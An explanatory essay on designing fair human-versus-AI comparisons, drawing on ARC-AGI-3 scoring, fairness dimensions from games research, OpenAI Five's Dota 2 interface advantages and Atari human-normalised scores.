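# Designing fair comparisons between human experts and AI systems

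## What a claim of human-level performance asserts

Researchers often assess an AI system by giving people the same task and comparing the results. The public tends to hear the outcome as a short claim, such as that the system "beats doctors" or has reached "human level". Such a claim should be based on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people, called baseliners, on the same task. Readers can't learn from the claim alone who the baseliners were, what each side was allowed to use, or what counted as doing well, and changing any of these can change which side performs better.

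One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another.

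The set-ups differ in their scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a "harness"), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. With the standard scaffold, Astra carried forward from turn to turn only the notes it selected. With the other, called the Provider Adapter, the software kept its internal reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. In July, OpenAI had described the effect of these two settings on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

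The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the adapter's role. The adapter stores the model's reasoning but does none of it, and a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago without any special setting. The criticism fits some other scaffolds better. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a handcrafted scaffold that raised the model Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. In that case, the scaffold's designers had supplied part of the solution.

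### The parts of the claim

Any claim of human-level performance has six parts, and a reader can check the claim by filling them in. Here are the six parts for Astra's 99.9%.

| Part | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Which system | GPT-6 Astra at "high" reasoning effort, with the Provider Adapter |
| Which people | Ten members of the public for each game, tested in person |
| Which task | 55 games withheld from the public, each new to the player |
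| Under which conditions | Turn by turn, with no instructions; the model's whole run cost $18,817 |
| Scored how | Number of actions, relative to a middling human finisher |
| What follows | For OpenAI, that the model "saturates" the benchmark; for some enthusiasts, that it amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) |

The scoring row leaves out the most detail. For each level of a game, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they needed and uses the median person as the human baseline. If that person needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for the level, with a cap slightly above the human mark. Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit rather than half. The choice of reference player also makes the test harder for the model, because the ranking excludes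 people who gave up on the level, and the median finisher is better than the median participant.

The rules also favour the machine by counting only moves that affect the game as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra's run cost roughly $340 a game, while the designers intended each game to take a person about 20 minutes. A ranking by cost might well be different.

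The foundation also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this figure isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9%. The 100% means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, which was the condition for including it. The 99.9% measures how efficiently Astra used its actions. ARC Prize found Astra ahead of people on that measure, with fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

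### Above which human?

"Human level" can mean that a system performs better than the average person, a typical professional, or the best human alive, or that it is as good as an expert for a particular purpose. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games, shows how much the threshold for "human-level" can vary with the reading, even on the same data. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that essentially every task could be solved by at least one human tester, yet only 62% of the 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded. A system that solved 80% of the tasks could therefore be accurately described as well above the average human attempt or well below what the testers achieved collectively.

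The score used to represent expert performance depends partly on how evaluators mark the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified themselves. A model scoring 70% would outperform the experts by the first figure but not the second. Models have since passed both. The choice of experts can change the score at least as much as the marking.

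Beating the best human is a stricter claim, and results that seem to show it often don't. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an officially certified gold-medal standard. But gold requires only reaching a threshold, so the result doesn't show whether any contestant scored higher.

Being fit for a purpose is different from matching a given level of human performance. OpenAI's GDPval collected 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals grade the results without knowing who had produced them. Margondai and colleagues report that the graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. That may be good enough for a first draft that somebody will check, but it may not be for work that goes straight to a client. Even a system that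 beats the typical expert on average can be unfit for a job if its rare errors are serious enough.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single reference point with a scale based on the share *p* of the world's population that would succeed at a task. A task's level is −log *p* to some base. With base 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. "Above human level" then becomes a statement about a position in a distribution. This is a sensible way to state the question, but nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. For now, the paper relies on a language model to extrapolate from groups that have taken tests, such as the pupils in international school surveys.

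### Performance and competence

Evaluators observe a score and infer a capability from it. Much of the argument over human-level claims is about that inference.

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, yet they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They already know about falling objects but lack control of their hands.

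Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which strengthened the evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

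Firestone wants the same discipline for machines. Image-recognition networks of the 2010s had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they would confidently label a patch of visual noise "crossword puzzle". Many took this as proof that the networks saw nothing the way people do. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. In another task, judging whether two shapes were the same or different, nine networks stayed at or near chance, though people find it trivial. Firestone found no constraint on either side that could explain this difference, so he counts it as a real gap in those networks.

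ARC-AGI-3 fits the pattern. Astra did score 62.7%, but that score understated what the model could do, because much of the shortfall disappeared once the model could keep its reasoning. In general, a low score is weak evidence of incapacity until someone has tried hard to raise it. That effort is called elicitation, and it means getting the best performance out of a model or a person through prompts, tools, training or pay.

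High scores can also mislead because a model may have seen the test items or their answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. While testing Gemini 3 on the older ARC puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own number code for colours, although the prompt had neither explained the code nor named the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. Even without contamination, a high score supports only a limited claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Astra's result impressive but not proof of AGI. In Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks and thought the key unknown was how robust its ability would prove.

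Human scores also measure performance, and they can understate what people know because baseliners get bored, misread instructions and run out of time. Sceptics of AI sometimes make the opposite mistake and compare a machine's actual output with that of an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. Comparing a model's average run with "humans can solve 100%" comes close to this, since few of the individual humans scored anywhere near 100%.

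### Equalised and as-used conditions

Suppose an accountant and a pocket calculator compete to add up 200 figures. Under equalised conditions, both face the same limits, with no outside tools and thirty seconds each once they have the figures. The calculator wins easily. Under as-used conditions, each works as it would in practice, with its own speed, tools and habits. Someone must now key all 200 numbers into the calculator, while the accountant gets the total at once from a spreadsheet that already holds them and may also notice that one invoice appears twice.

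Both contests are legitimate, the equalised one for comparing ability at arithmetic and the as-used one for deciding whom to hire. The error is to run one and report its result as the result of the other. Equalising helps the machine here, but it can also hurt it, for example if an organiser slows the calculator down to the accountant's pace.

Real comparisons usually fall somewhere in between. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 83% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 22% for generalist physicians working without reference materials and 36% for physicians who could consult them. Access to these materials, which doctors use every day, cut the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores can be read in the same way. The standard scaffold is the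 same for every model, while the adapter is closer to how a customer with OpenAI's settings switched on would use the model.

Sometimes there is no sensible way to equalise conditions. Firestone notes that psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give adult humans money and rats water or cocaine, because giving a rat dollars would nominally match the conditions but would not test how it learns.

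### Who relies on these comparisons

Forecasters need a measure that stays meaningful after models have exhausted a given test, and human effort provides one. The best-known example is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time the task takes a human. Romero and colleagues argue that human references help show policymakers which jobs AI could automate and what risks it brings, since everyone has some intuition of what people can do. AI laboratories use baselines to judge whether a model has reached the level of a trained specialist in a dangerous field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, therefore calls for laboratories to describe their human participants or explain why they had none. Laboratories also use baselines to advertise, and Margondai and colleagues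 observe that most of the strongest headline results come from the companies whose systems won.

A claim of human-level performance can involve a large inference from study results to practice. In 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla surveyed hundreds of studies in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and concluded that in cognitive medical tasks, AI alone is likely to do better than physicians working with or without it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of those studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*. His objection concerns the difference between study conditions and patient care, not the scores themselves.

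Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about an algorithm's success need rigorous comparison with people on the same task. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found a human baseline in only about a third. Their coding table records a baseline in 146 cases and none in 305, a total of 451 rather than 445. The 32.4% in their main text matches the larger total, but the share is about a third with either. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. The review may miss benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so these shares could be higher or lower across all benchmarks in use.

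## What makes a comparison fair, and whether full fairness is possible

An organiser who wants to equalise conditions has to decide which differences between a person and a machine to remove. The most useful list of these differences comes from games research, in *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019). Its working definition is that a contest is unfair if circumstances that "should not affect the game" substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if players who could lift more weight got better pieces, but it is fair for weightlifting to reward that strength.

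### Seven dimensions

Canaan and colleagues sort the usual complaints about matches between people and machines into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides get the same information in the same form? | A person sees part of the map on a screen; a program reads a list of objects with their positions |
| Output | Do both act by the same means, with the same speed and precision? | A person has to aim a mouse; a program just names its target |
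| Experience | Have both practised for as long, under the same conditions? | A program can play for more years in training than a person can live |
| Knowledge | Have both had access to the same information compiled by others? | A chess program looks up its opening moves in a stored table |
| Compute | Do both have the same processing power? | A program examines far more future positions than a person can |
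| Psychological | Do emotion and fatigue affect both? | A person tires, or takes fright, in a long match |
| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the world outside the game? | A person expects coins to be worth collecting and cracked walls to break |

Some of these are hard to measure. For example, it is difficult to use energy to compare the compute of a human and an AI system, because the brain also runs the body and it is hard to tell how much of its energy goes into the game.

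The boundaries are also blurred. The paper puts pre-trained neural networks under knowledge, yet a network that trained by playing against itself learned from what most people would call experience. Which side has the advantage can also depend on whether one counts what came before the test session. A language model has read far more than any baseliner, but in the session itself the baseliner may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the bare question, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers don't often allow for this. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), they use the gap between competence and performance almost exclusively to question a model's successes rather than its failures.

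Which dimensions matter depends on the game. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed its stones on the board. Giving it a camera and a robot arm would not have made it better at Go, and probably would not have made the match fairer. The balance also shifts over time. In 2019, Canaan and colleagues saw common sense as a large advantage for people. Today's language models also have common-sense knowledge, such as what coins and cracked walls are for in a game, so that advantage is now much smaller.

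### The impossibility argument

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a game between a person and an AI system can never be a completely fair test of the two. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

- A completely fair comparison requires the two sides to be equal on every dimension.
- AI systems differ from people on all of them.
- Equality on all of them would require a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human history behind it.

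If all of this is right, no one could fairly compare a machine with a human unless the machine were, for practical purposes, human.

The demand for equality on every dimension is the weakest part of the paper's argument, and the best evidence against it is in the paper itself. Contests between people regulate input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but mostly treat other differences as skill. Spectators admire a player who knows more openings, calculates further ahead or keeps her nerve, though they may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. If fairness required equality on every dimension, no chess game between two people would be fair. Sports also leave some bodily differences unregulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) gives the example of Marfan syndrome, which no sport regulates even though the long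 limbs and flexible joints it causes help swimmers and basketball players.

A defender of the argument could reply that people differ from each other within a narrow range, while the gap between a person and a machine can be enormous. The reply has some merit. A player may accept a rival who has practised twice as long but object to one with up to 200 years of practice, the figure that *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (Madan, 2020) quotes for each agent of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. But the reply makes fairness depend on how large a difference is and how it affects the result, which gives up the demand for complete equality. Identical conditions wouldn't guarantee fairness anyway, as the example of paying rats in dollars showed.

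One difference that nobody can remove is enough to rule out complete equality, and a machine's lack of nerves or of a childhood is such a difference. This is true even though AI systems don't differ from people on every dimension. Differences in input and output hardly matter in Go, and designers can narrow the gap elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it imposed a reaction time on its program for the team game Dota 2. But designers seldom close the gap completely. Even a program that plays from the pixels on the screen, and so seems to see what a person sees, can judge much more accurately than a person whether a target is within range of a spell.

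The claim that only a human could be equal on every dimension is true if equality means sharing every trait. But an organiser can sometimes compensate for a difference without reproducing it, as golfers do with handicaps. Canaan and colleagues consider adding random errors to a program's judgement in tense positions, to stand in for human nerves. They think this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player, but that doesn't prove it can't work. The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how much nerves weaken a champion's play, so nobody could set the size of the handicap.

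Organisers could instead give the person what the machine has. If the program uses a table of openings, the human may use one too. If it simulates moves to look ahead, the human may try moves out on spare boards. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a mind can extend into tools outside the head, and on that view such aids are a legitimate part of the player. Canaan and colleagues consider the extreme case. If a complete game-playing program also counts as an aid, the same program could choose every move for both sides in a "human versus AI" match. Both sides would then have the same knowledge and computing power, but the result would not measure the human's ability.

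Restricting the machine has a similar end point. An organiser could forbid stored tables, then looking ahead, then anything else that seems like mere calculation. Everything a computer does is calculation of some kind, so no machine achievement could count by that standard.

So complete equality is impossible, and pursuing it far enough would destroy the comparison. Canaan and colleagues don't infer that results from unequal contests are worthless, but they do claim that success in a single game can't establish human-level intelligence. This further claim is much better supported, though it has little to do with fairness. Even after winning at Go under impeccable conditions, a program could still be unable to play on a board of a different size without more training.

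### Equalising only some things

A more modest aim is to equalise only what the contest is supposed to be about. RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, has the goal of fielding a team of robots that can beat the best human soccer team by 2050. The current rules of soccer don't limit a player's size, shape or moving parts. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) observe in *The human in the loop* that engineers could build a goalkeeper as large as the goal, or an attacker that fires the ball from a cannon, but "nobody would be particularly impressed".

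Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010), in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, looked for restrictions that would keep the game recognisable. Robots should not be so fast, strong or precise that they no longer count as human-like. Teammates should differ somewhat in their abilities and communicate only through sounds that people can hear. A robot coach should work under similar conditions to a human one. If robots won under such rules, most people would presumably agree that they had won at soccer.

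The philosopher Bernard Suits gives a reason to care about the means as well as the result. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Dropping a golf ball into the hole by hand is efficient, but it isn't golf. Similarly, the robot with the cannon gets the ball into the net without being good at soccer.

People can disagree, though, about which obstacles are essential. Rossi and colleagues ask whether a game is still soccer if one player runs twice as fast as the others, or if a single program controls the whole team, and no obvious authority can settle such questions. The approach is also of little use outside games, because a hospital, for example, has no reason to preserve an obstacle for its own sake.

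*When Are We Done with Games?* (2019) treats each competitor as a black box and judges fairness only by perception and motor action, not by how the machine was trained or how it chooses moves. This simpler approach is close to the practice of human sport, and it spares the organiser from comparing a brain with a computer. Even by this relatively lenient standard, the paper concluded that AI had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because its wins over top professionals had come in limited competition formats and restricted versions of the games.

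Madan suggests helping the human players instead of restricting the program, by letting them slow the game down and time each button press to the exact frame. He thinks nobody would be surprised that a program reacts faster than a person, and that the interesting part is its strategy. On the Atari game Seaquest, the record on a community website with strict reporting rules was 276,510 points, while players with such tools had reached the maximum of 999,999. But slowing the game down also gives people more time to think, so the comparison could favor them if the program had to decide in real time.

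None of these proposals tries to equalise practice. For François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, practice is the very thing to measure. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, a system scores, on average across tasks:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

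Priors are what the system knows at the start, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test goes beyond what training prepared the system for. A fair comparison of intelligence needs a set of tasks that both sides can learn, a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and roughly similar priors, since nobody can fully quantify priors. The side that needs less experience to reach the fixed level is more intelligent.

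Suppose a person needs 500 rounds to reach a certain strength at a new game and a program needs 500,000. If their priors were similar, the person would be the far more efficient learner, however much stronger the program later became. Chollet says that comparing the maximum skill of each side is not a comparison of intelligence. He also says that his definition of intelligence isn't the only valid one.

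The same StarCraft victory could be fair by the black-box standard and useless by Chollet's, because the first is for claims about playing well and the second is for claims about learning efficiently.

### Fairness depends on the conclusion

This suggests that an advantage makes a comparison unfair when it changes the result without supporting the conclusion someone wants to draw. Whether an advantage is a problem therefore depends on the conclusion.

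As early as 1950, in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written questions and answers with a hidden person or machine. He chose conditions that would not penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100. That would be a dismal result for a calculator, but it does no harm to a machine trying to pass as a person and may even help it.

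If a program beats experts at a real-time strategy game and gives commands faster and more precisely than any of them could, should its speed count in the comparison? *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recounts that many observers complained that AlphaStar had this advantage.

If a comparison is meant to show that a program is a better strategist than a human, the program shouldn't be able to act faster than a human can. A crude plan can win when it is executed perfectly, so a win wouldn't show which side had the better plan. Limiting the program to human speed only after training would also distort the comparison, because good strategy depends partly on what a player can carry out, and the program learned its strategy for much faster play. To test it fairly as a strategist, its developers would have to retrain it under the limit.

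If the claim is that similar software could replace people who dispatch delivery vans, its speed should count, because the employer would benefit from it. Everything else that comes with using the software should count too, including its cost and the time people spend checking its work. Canaan and colleagues note that replacing workers is impractical if the system costs several times as much as hiring a person. Checking can also cancel out much of the gain in speed. Suppose a dispatcher needs 60 minutes to plan a day's routes, and the software needs one minute but somebody then spends 20 minutes checking the plan. The job now takes 21 minutes, which is about three times faster than before, although the software alone is 60 times faster than the dispatcher.

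If the claim is about danger, for example that somebody could use such a program to direct a swarm of armed drones, the program's speed should count in full. Limiting it to human speed would make it look safer than it is. Suits argues that players accept a game's restrictions so that the game can take place, but an attacker has accepted no such restrictions. A danger assessment should still leave out advantages that the program would have only in the game. If the game software supplied an exact list of enemy positions and a battlefield would not, that advantage would inflate the estimate of danger, even if speed was counted correctly.

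This view lets evaluators redefine the purpose of a test after seeing the results. A company whose system won through speed, for example, can claim that the contest was always about usefulness. Evaluators can prevent this by stating before the test what conclusion it is meant to support and which advantages should count.

It also gives little guidance when the conclusion is vague. *Just aware enough* (2026) describes AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo's distinction between evaluating tasks and evaluating abilities. For a specialised system, it may be enough to know whether it does the task. To support a claim about a general ability, the evaluator also has to rule out success by memorisation or by gaming the test. "Human-level intelligence" is about as general as a claim can be, and it doesn't specify which advantages are part of intelligence and which are incidental. The impossibility argument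 largely holds here, because people disagree about what the conditions are supposed to test, so no choice of conditions will satisfy everyone.

### Evaluating people who work with AI

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that the field should shift its attention from contests between people and AI to how well they perform together, mainly because benchmarks influence what developers build. If developers compete to beat people working alone, they will tend to build systems that replace people, and will neglect useful habits such as asking clarifying questions or admitting uncertainty. The paper also cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not necessarily the best teammate, because people struggled to predict what a more complex model would do.

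As a first trial, they suggest giving software developers real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with an AI in real time, and a person and an AI working at different times. The researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the trial, to see whether working with it had improved their skills.

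Comparing people who have an AI with people who don't would avoid much of the fairness problem, because researchers don't have to decide how much computing equals a given amount of human thinking. If they assign people to the two groups at random, differences in experience or nerves should roughly balance out. But some people are much better at working with AI than others, which creates a new difficulty, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this particularly important to measure. Having an AI also doesn't always help. They cite one study in which people and AI together assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone, and a review that found that an AI teammate often reduces coordination and trust.

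The proposal is more convincing as an addition to tests of AI alone than as a replacement for them. Most of the argument concerns the kind of AI that developers ought to build, and a measurement can be accurate even if it encourages the wrong products. Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests of AI alone measure something different. They would keep these tests as a cheap first screening, followed by tests with simulated users and then, for systems close to release, tests with real participants.

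They point out that tests for misuse are already, in essence, tests of a team, because the worry is what a malicious person could do with the model's help. Testing the model alone would greatly underestimate that risk. But a system running unattended has no human partner, so tests of the harm it might cause in that setting shouldn't include one.

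## Interfaces: what each side can see and do

A player's interface is what she can perceive of the task and how she can act on it. One side has an interface advantage if it gets more information than the other, gets it in a form that is easier to use, or needs less work to turn a decision into an action.

A speed advantage is separate from an interface advantage. If two equally quick players play the same video game and one has a second monitor that lists every enemy's health, she will win more often. Making her wait before each move won't take away that information. People tend to confuse the two advantages because a better interface also saves time, so a player who never has to open a menu seems to think faster.

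### What OpenAI Five could see and do

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and fog hides the parts of the map that the team's units can't see. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. The network learned by playing against itself.

A human Dota 2 player sees a section of the map on a monitor and has to click on things to learn more about them. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values from the game software 7.5 times a second. These covered up to 189 units and included each one's position, attack damage and recent health (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI took care to leave out anything a human player couldn't find out, but some of the values weren't shown on the screen. For example, a script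 used visible events to work out how long ago a unit had last attacked, or whether it was attacking the hero in question. Good players make such inferences too, but doing so takes some of their attention.

Giving commands was also easier for the program. It chose an action, a target from the list of units and sometimes an offset from that target, so it never misclicked. The software also removed many impossible commands from the program's options, such as spells that weren't ready yet.

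The interface limited the program in some ways. The program could aim only at points on a coarse 9 × 9 grid around a unit. Early versions also got no information about areas where projectiles were landing, which humans see at once. OpenAI (2018) observed that the network learned to walk out of these areas anyway, because its health was dropping. Human-written rules handled some of the play, including buying items and steering the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

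Vice wrote that OpenAI Five "plays like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". The mouse comparison is apt, because a professional team had been disqualified from a tournament that June over a player's programmable mouse. Telepathy is an exaggeration, but the five copies did share information that human teammates would have to talk to share. They had no channel for sending each other messages, but they received almost identical information, and the final version also pooled part of what each copy had extracted from it.

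Before a match in August 2018, OpenAI raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, much closer to a human's, and saw no sign that its play changed. Austin Walsh, who lost two games to it in that match, told Vice that it knew exactly how much damage its heroes could do and attacked the moment someone stood in the wrong place. His complaint is largely about the interface, and slowing the program's reactions doesn't resolve it.

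Berner and colleagues acknowledge the differences but don't believe they introduced significant bias. Having the same program play through a screen and a mouse could settle this, but OpenAI didn't run that experiment because rendering the screen for every training game would have taken thousands of graphics processors.

### Which game did it win?

The match record offers some indirect evidence. It also shows that the rules kept changing.

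| Date | Opponents | Heroes and couriers | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | Pool of 18 heroes; five invulnerable couriers | Won 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 (private) | Team Secret, professionals | Several couriers | Lost 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Line-ups chosen by a third party; one vulnerable courier | Lost both games |
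| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Pool of 17 heroes; one vulnerable courier | Won 2–0 |

The program had structured data and perfect aim in all of these matches, so the interface alone wasn't enough to beat top professionals. OpenAI attributes the improvement by April to eight times as much training computation. That explanation is plausible, but the program might still have needed its interface advantage to beat OG.

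Under the courier rule, five couriers constantly delivered healing items, which let the program's heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI dropped the rule shortly before the two losses in late August, but didn't think the change had caused them. The private games support this, since Team Secret had already won two out of three under the old rule.

The limit on heroes was more serious, and it still applied in April. Dota 2 had 117 heroes, and OpenAI Five could play 17. Two teams of five can be drawn from 17 heroes in 4.9 million ways, compared with about 22 quadrillion for the full set. With so few possibilities, the program could estimate its chance of winning for every pair of teams in advance, then choose its heroes by working through the opponents' possible replies. After OG's first pick in the first game, its estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The small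 pool therefore kept the champions from using much of their knowledge and made possible a drafting aid that they didn't have.

Line-ups can decide a game. OpenAI (2018) reports that in the last game on 5 August, the audience deliberately chose a weak line-up of heroes for the program. Before play began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost.

It's unclear whether OpenAI Five could have learned to play the rest of the heroes as well. In a later experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but this covered just the early stages of learning. When OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 before the OG match, play with the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players, well short of professional play, before time ran out. So OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a reduced version of their game.

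A few days after beating OG, OpenAI let anyone play against the program online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. This counts 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, sometimes before the fighting had even started. Without those, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%, so the counting rule makes little difference. (GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combines the 4,075 wins from one count with the percentage from the other.)

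Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that 29 teams shared the 42 human wins and that a single team had ten of them. According to Canaan and colleagues, that team won its ten games in a row. A team with a 0.6% chance in each game would almost never do that, so these players had presumably found something that worked repeatedly, even though the program still had all its advantages. OG, by contrast, had only two games in which to look for a weakness. Walsh had predicted after his defeat that once people found a weakness, the program wouldn't be able to correct itself. OpenAI's Greg Brockman pointed out, however, that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that defeats hand-programmed bots.

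### Why playing from the screen is only a partial remedy

The obvious remedy is to make the program get its input from the screen. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, called for this after the August match. DeepMind made a smaller change of this kind when it had AlphaStar move a camera around the StarCraft II map.

A program that reads pixels no longer gets a ready-made list of facts, but it still takes in the whole picture at once, while a person sees sharply only where she is looking. Canaan and colleagues mention the human eye's blind spot and poor resolution towards its edges. Reading pixels also doesn't change how the program acts. If it still sends its commands straight to the game, it will hit targets that a person would have to find with a mouse.

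Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the model Grok, went further in November 2025. He challenged the best human team at League of Legends, a game much like Dota 2, to a match in 2026. Grok 5 would watch the monitor through a camera and would react and click no faster than a human (Sheep Esports, *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team*, 2025). The world champions, T1, accepted, and PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reported that a co-founder of the game's publisher was also interested. No result seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

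Musk's conditions would have removed most, but not all, of OpenAI Five's advantage in seeing. As quoted in *TLoL* (2025), they limited the camera to what a person with 20/20 vision would see, but people see that sharply only at the centre of their gaze. A camera that was equally sharp across the whole monitor would capture more detail than any player sees. The two announced conditions also don't specify whether Grok would have to move a real mouse or could send exact coordinates, which matters too.

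For simpler games, the hardware for a more complete match exists. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a platform on which a camera films the game and small motors move a real joystick. In 2019, Canaan and colleagues regarded a robotic arm on a controller as an extreme demand that would distract researchers from other problems. That is fair if the claim is about strategy, but physically operating the controls is part of the task if the claim is that a machine can replace a person at them.

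### Atari: the buttons and the reference player

Atari games have been a standard test for learning programs since the early 2010s, and here both sides do work from the picture. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score is what a player gets by pressing buttons at random. A result of 0% means the program is no better than that, and 100% means it equals the human.

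The human in the formula is a professional games tester whose scores Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 along with their program DQN. These scores are low. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put the human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%, so a program that scores 2,000% could still be less than halfway to the record.

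In the Atari game Alien, random play scores 227.8 and the human tester scored 7,127.7. One program in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) scored 48,735. That is 703% of human performance if random play counts as 0% and the tester's score as 100%, but only 19% if the world record counts as 100%.

Some superhuman claims still hold when the comparison is with human records instead of the tester's scores. *Agent57* (2020), subtitled *Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark*, reports an average of almost 1,000,000 points on Seaquest, more than three times the human record that Madan cites. But the benchmark in the subtitle is the tester's scores. Researchers still use these scores, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). That does no harm when the aim is to put different games on a common scale, since any fixed reference will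 do.

The rules about buttons also mattered. The Atari console allows 18 different actions, but many researchers gave their programs only the actions that do something in the game being played, so the programs didn't have to learn which ones those were. On the usual software, the games also run identically every time, so a program can memorise a successful series of button presses and replay it without reacting to the game. A rule known as "sticky actions" prevents this by repeating the previous action with a probability of 25%, whatever the program chooses.

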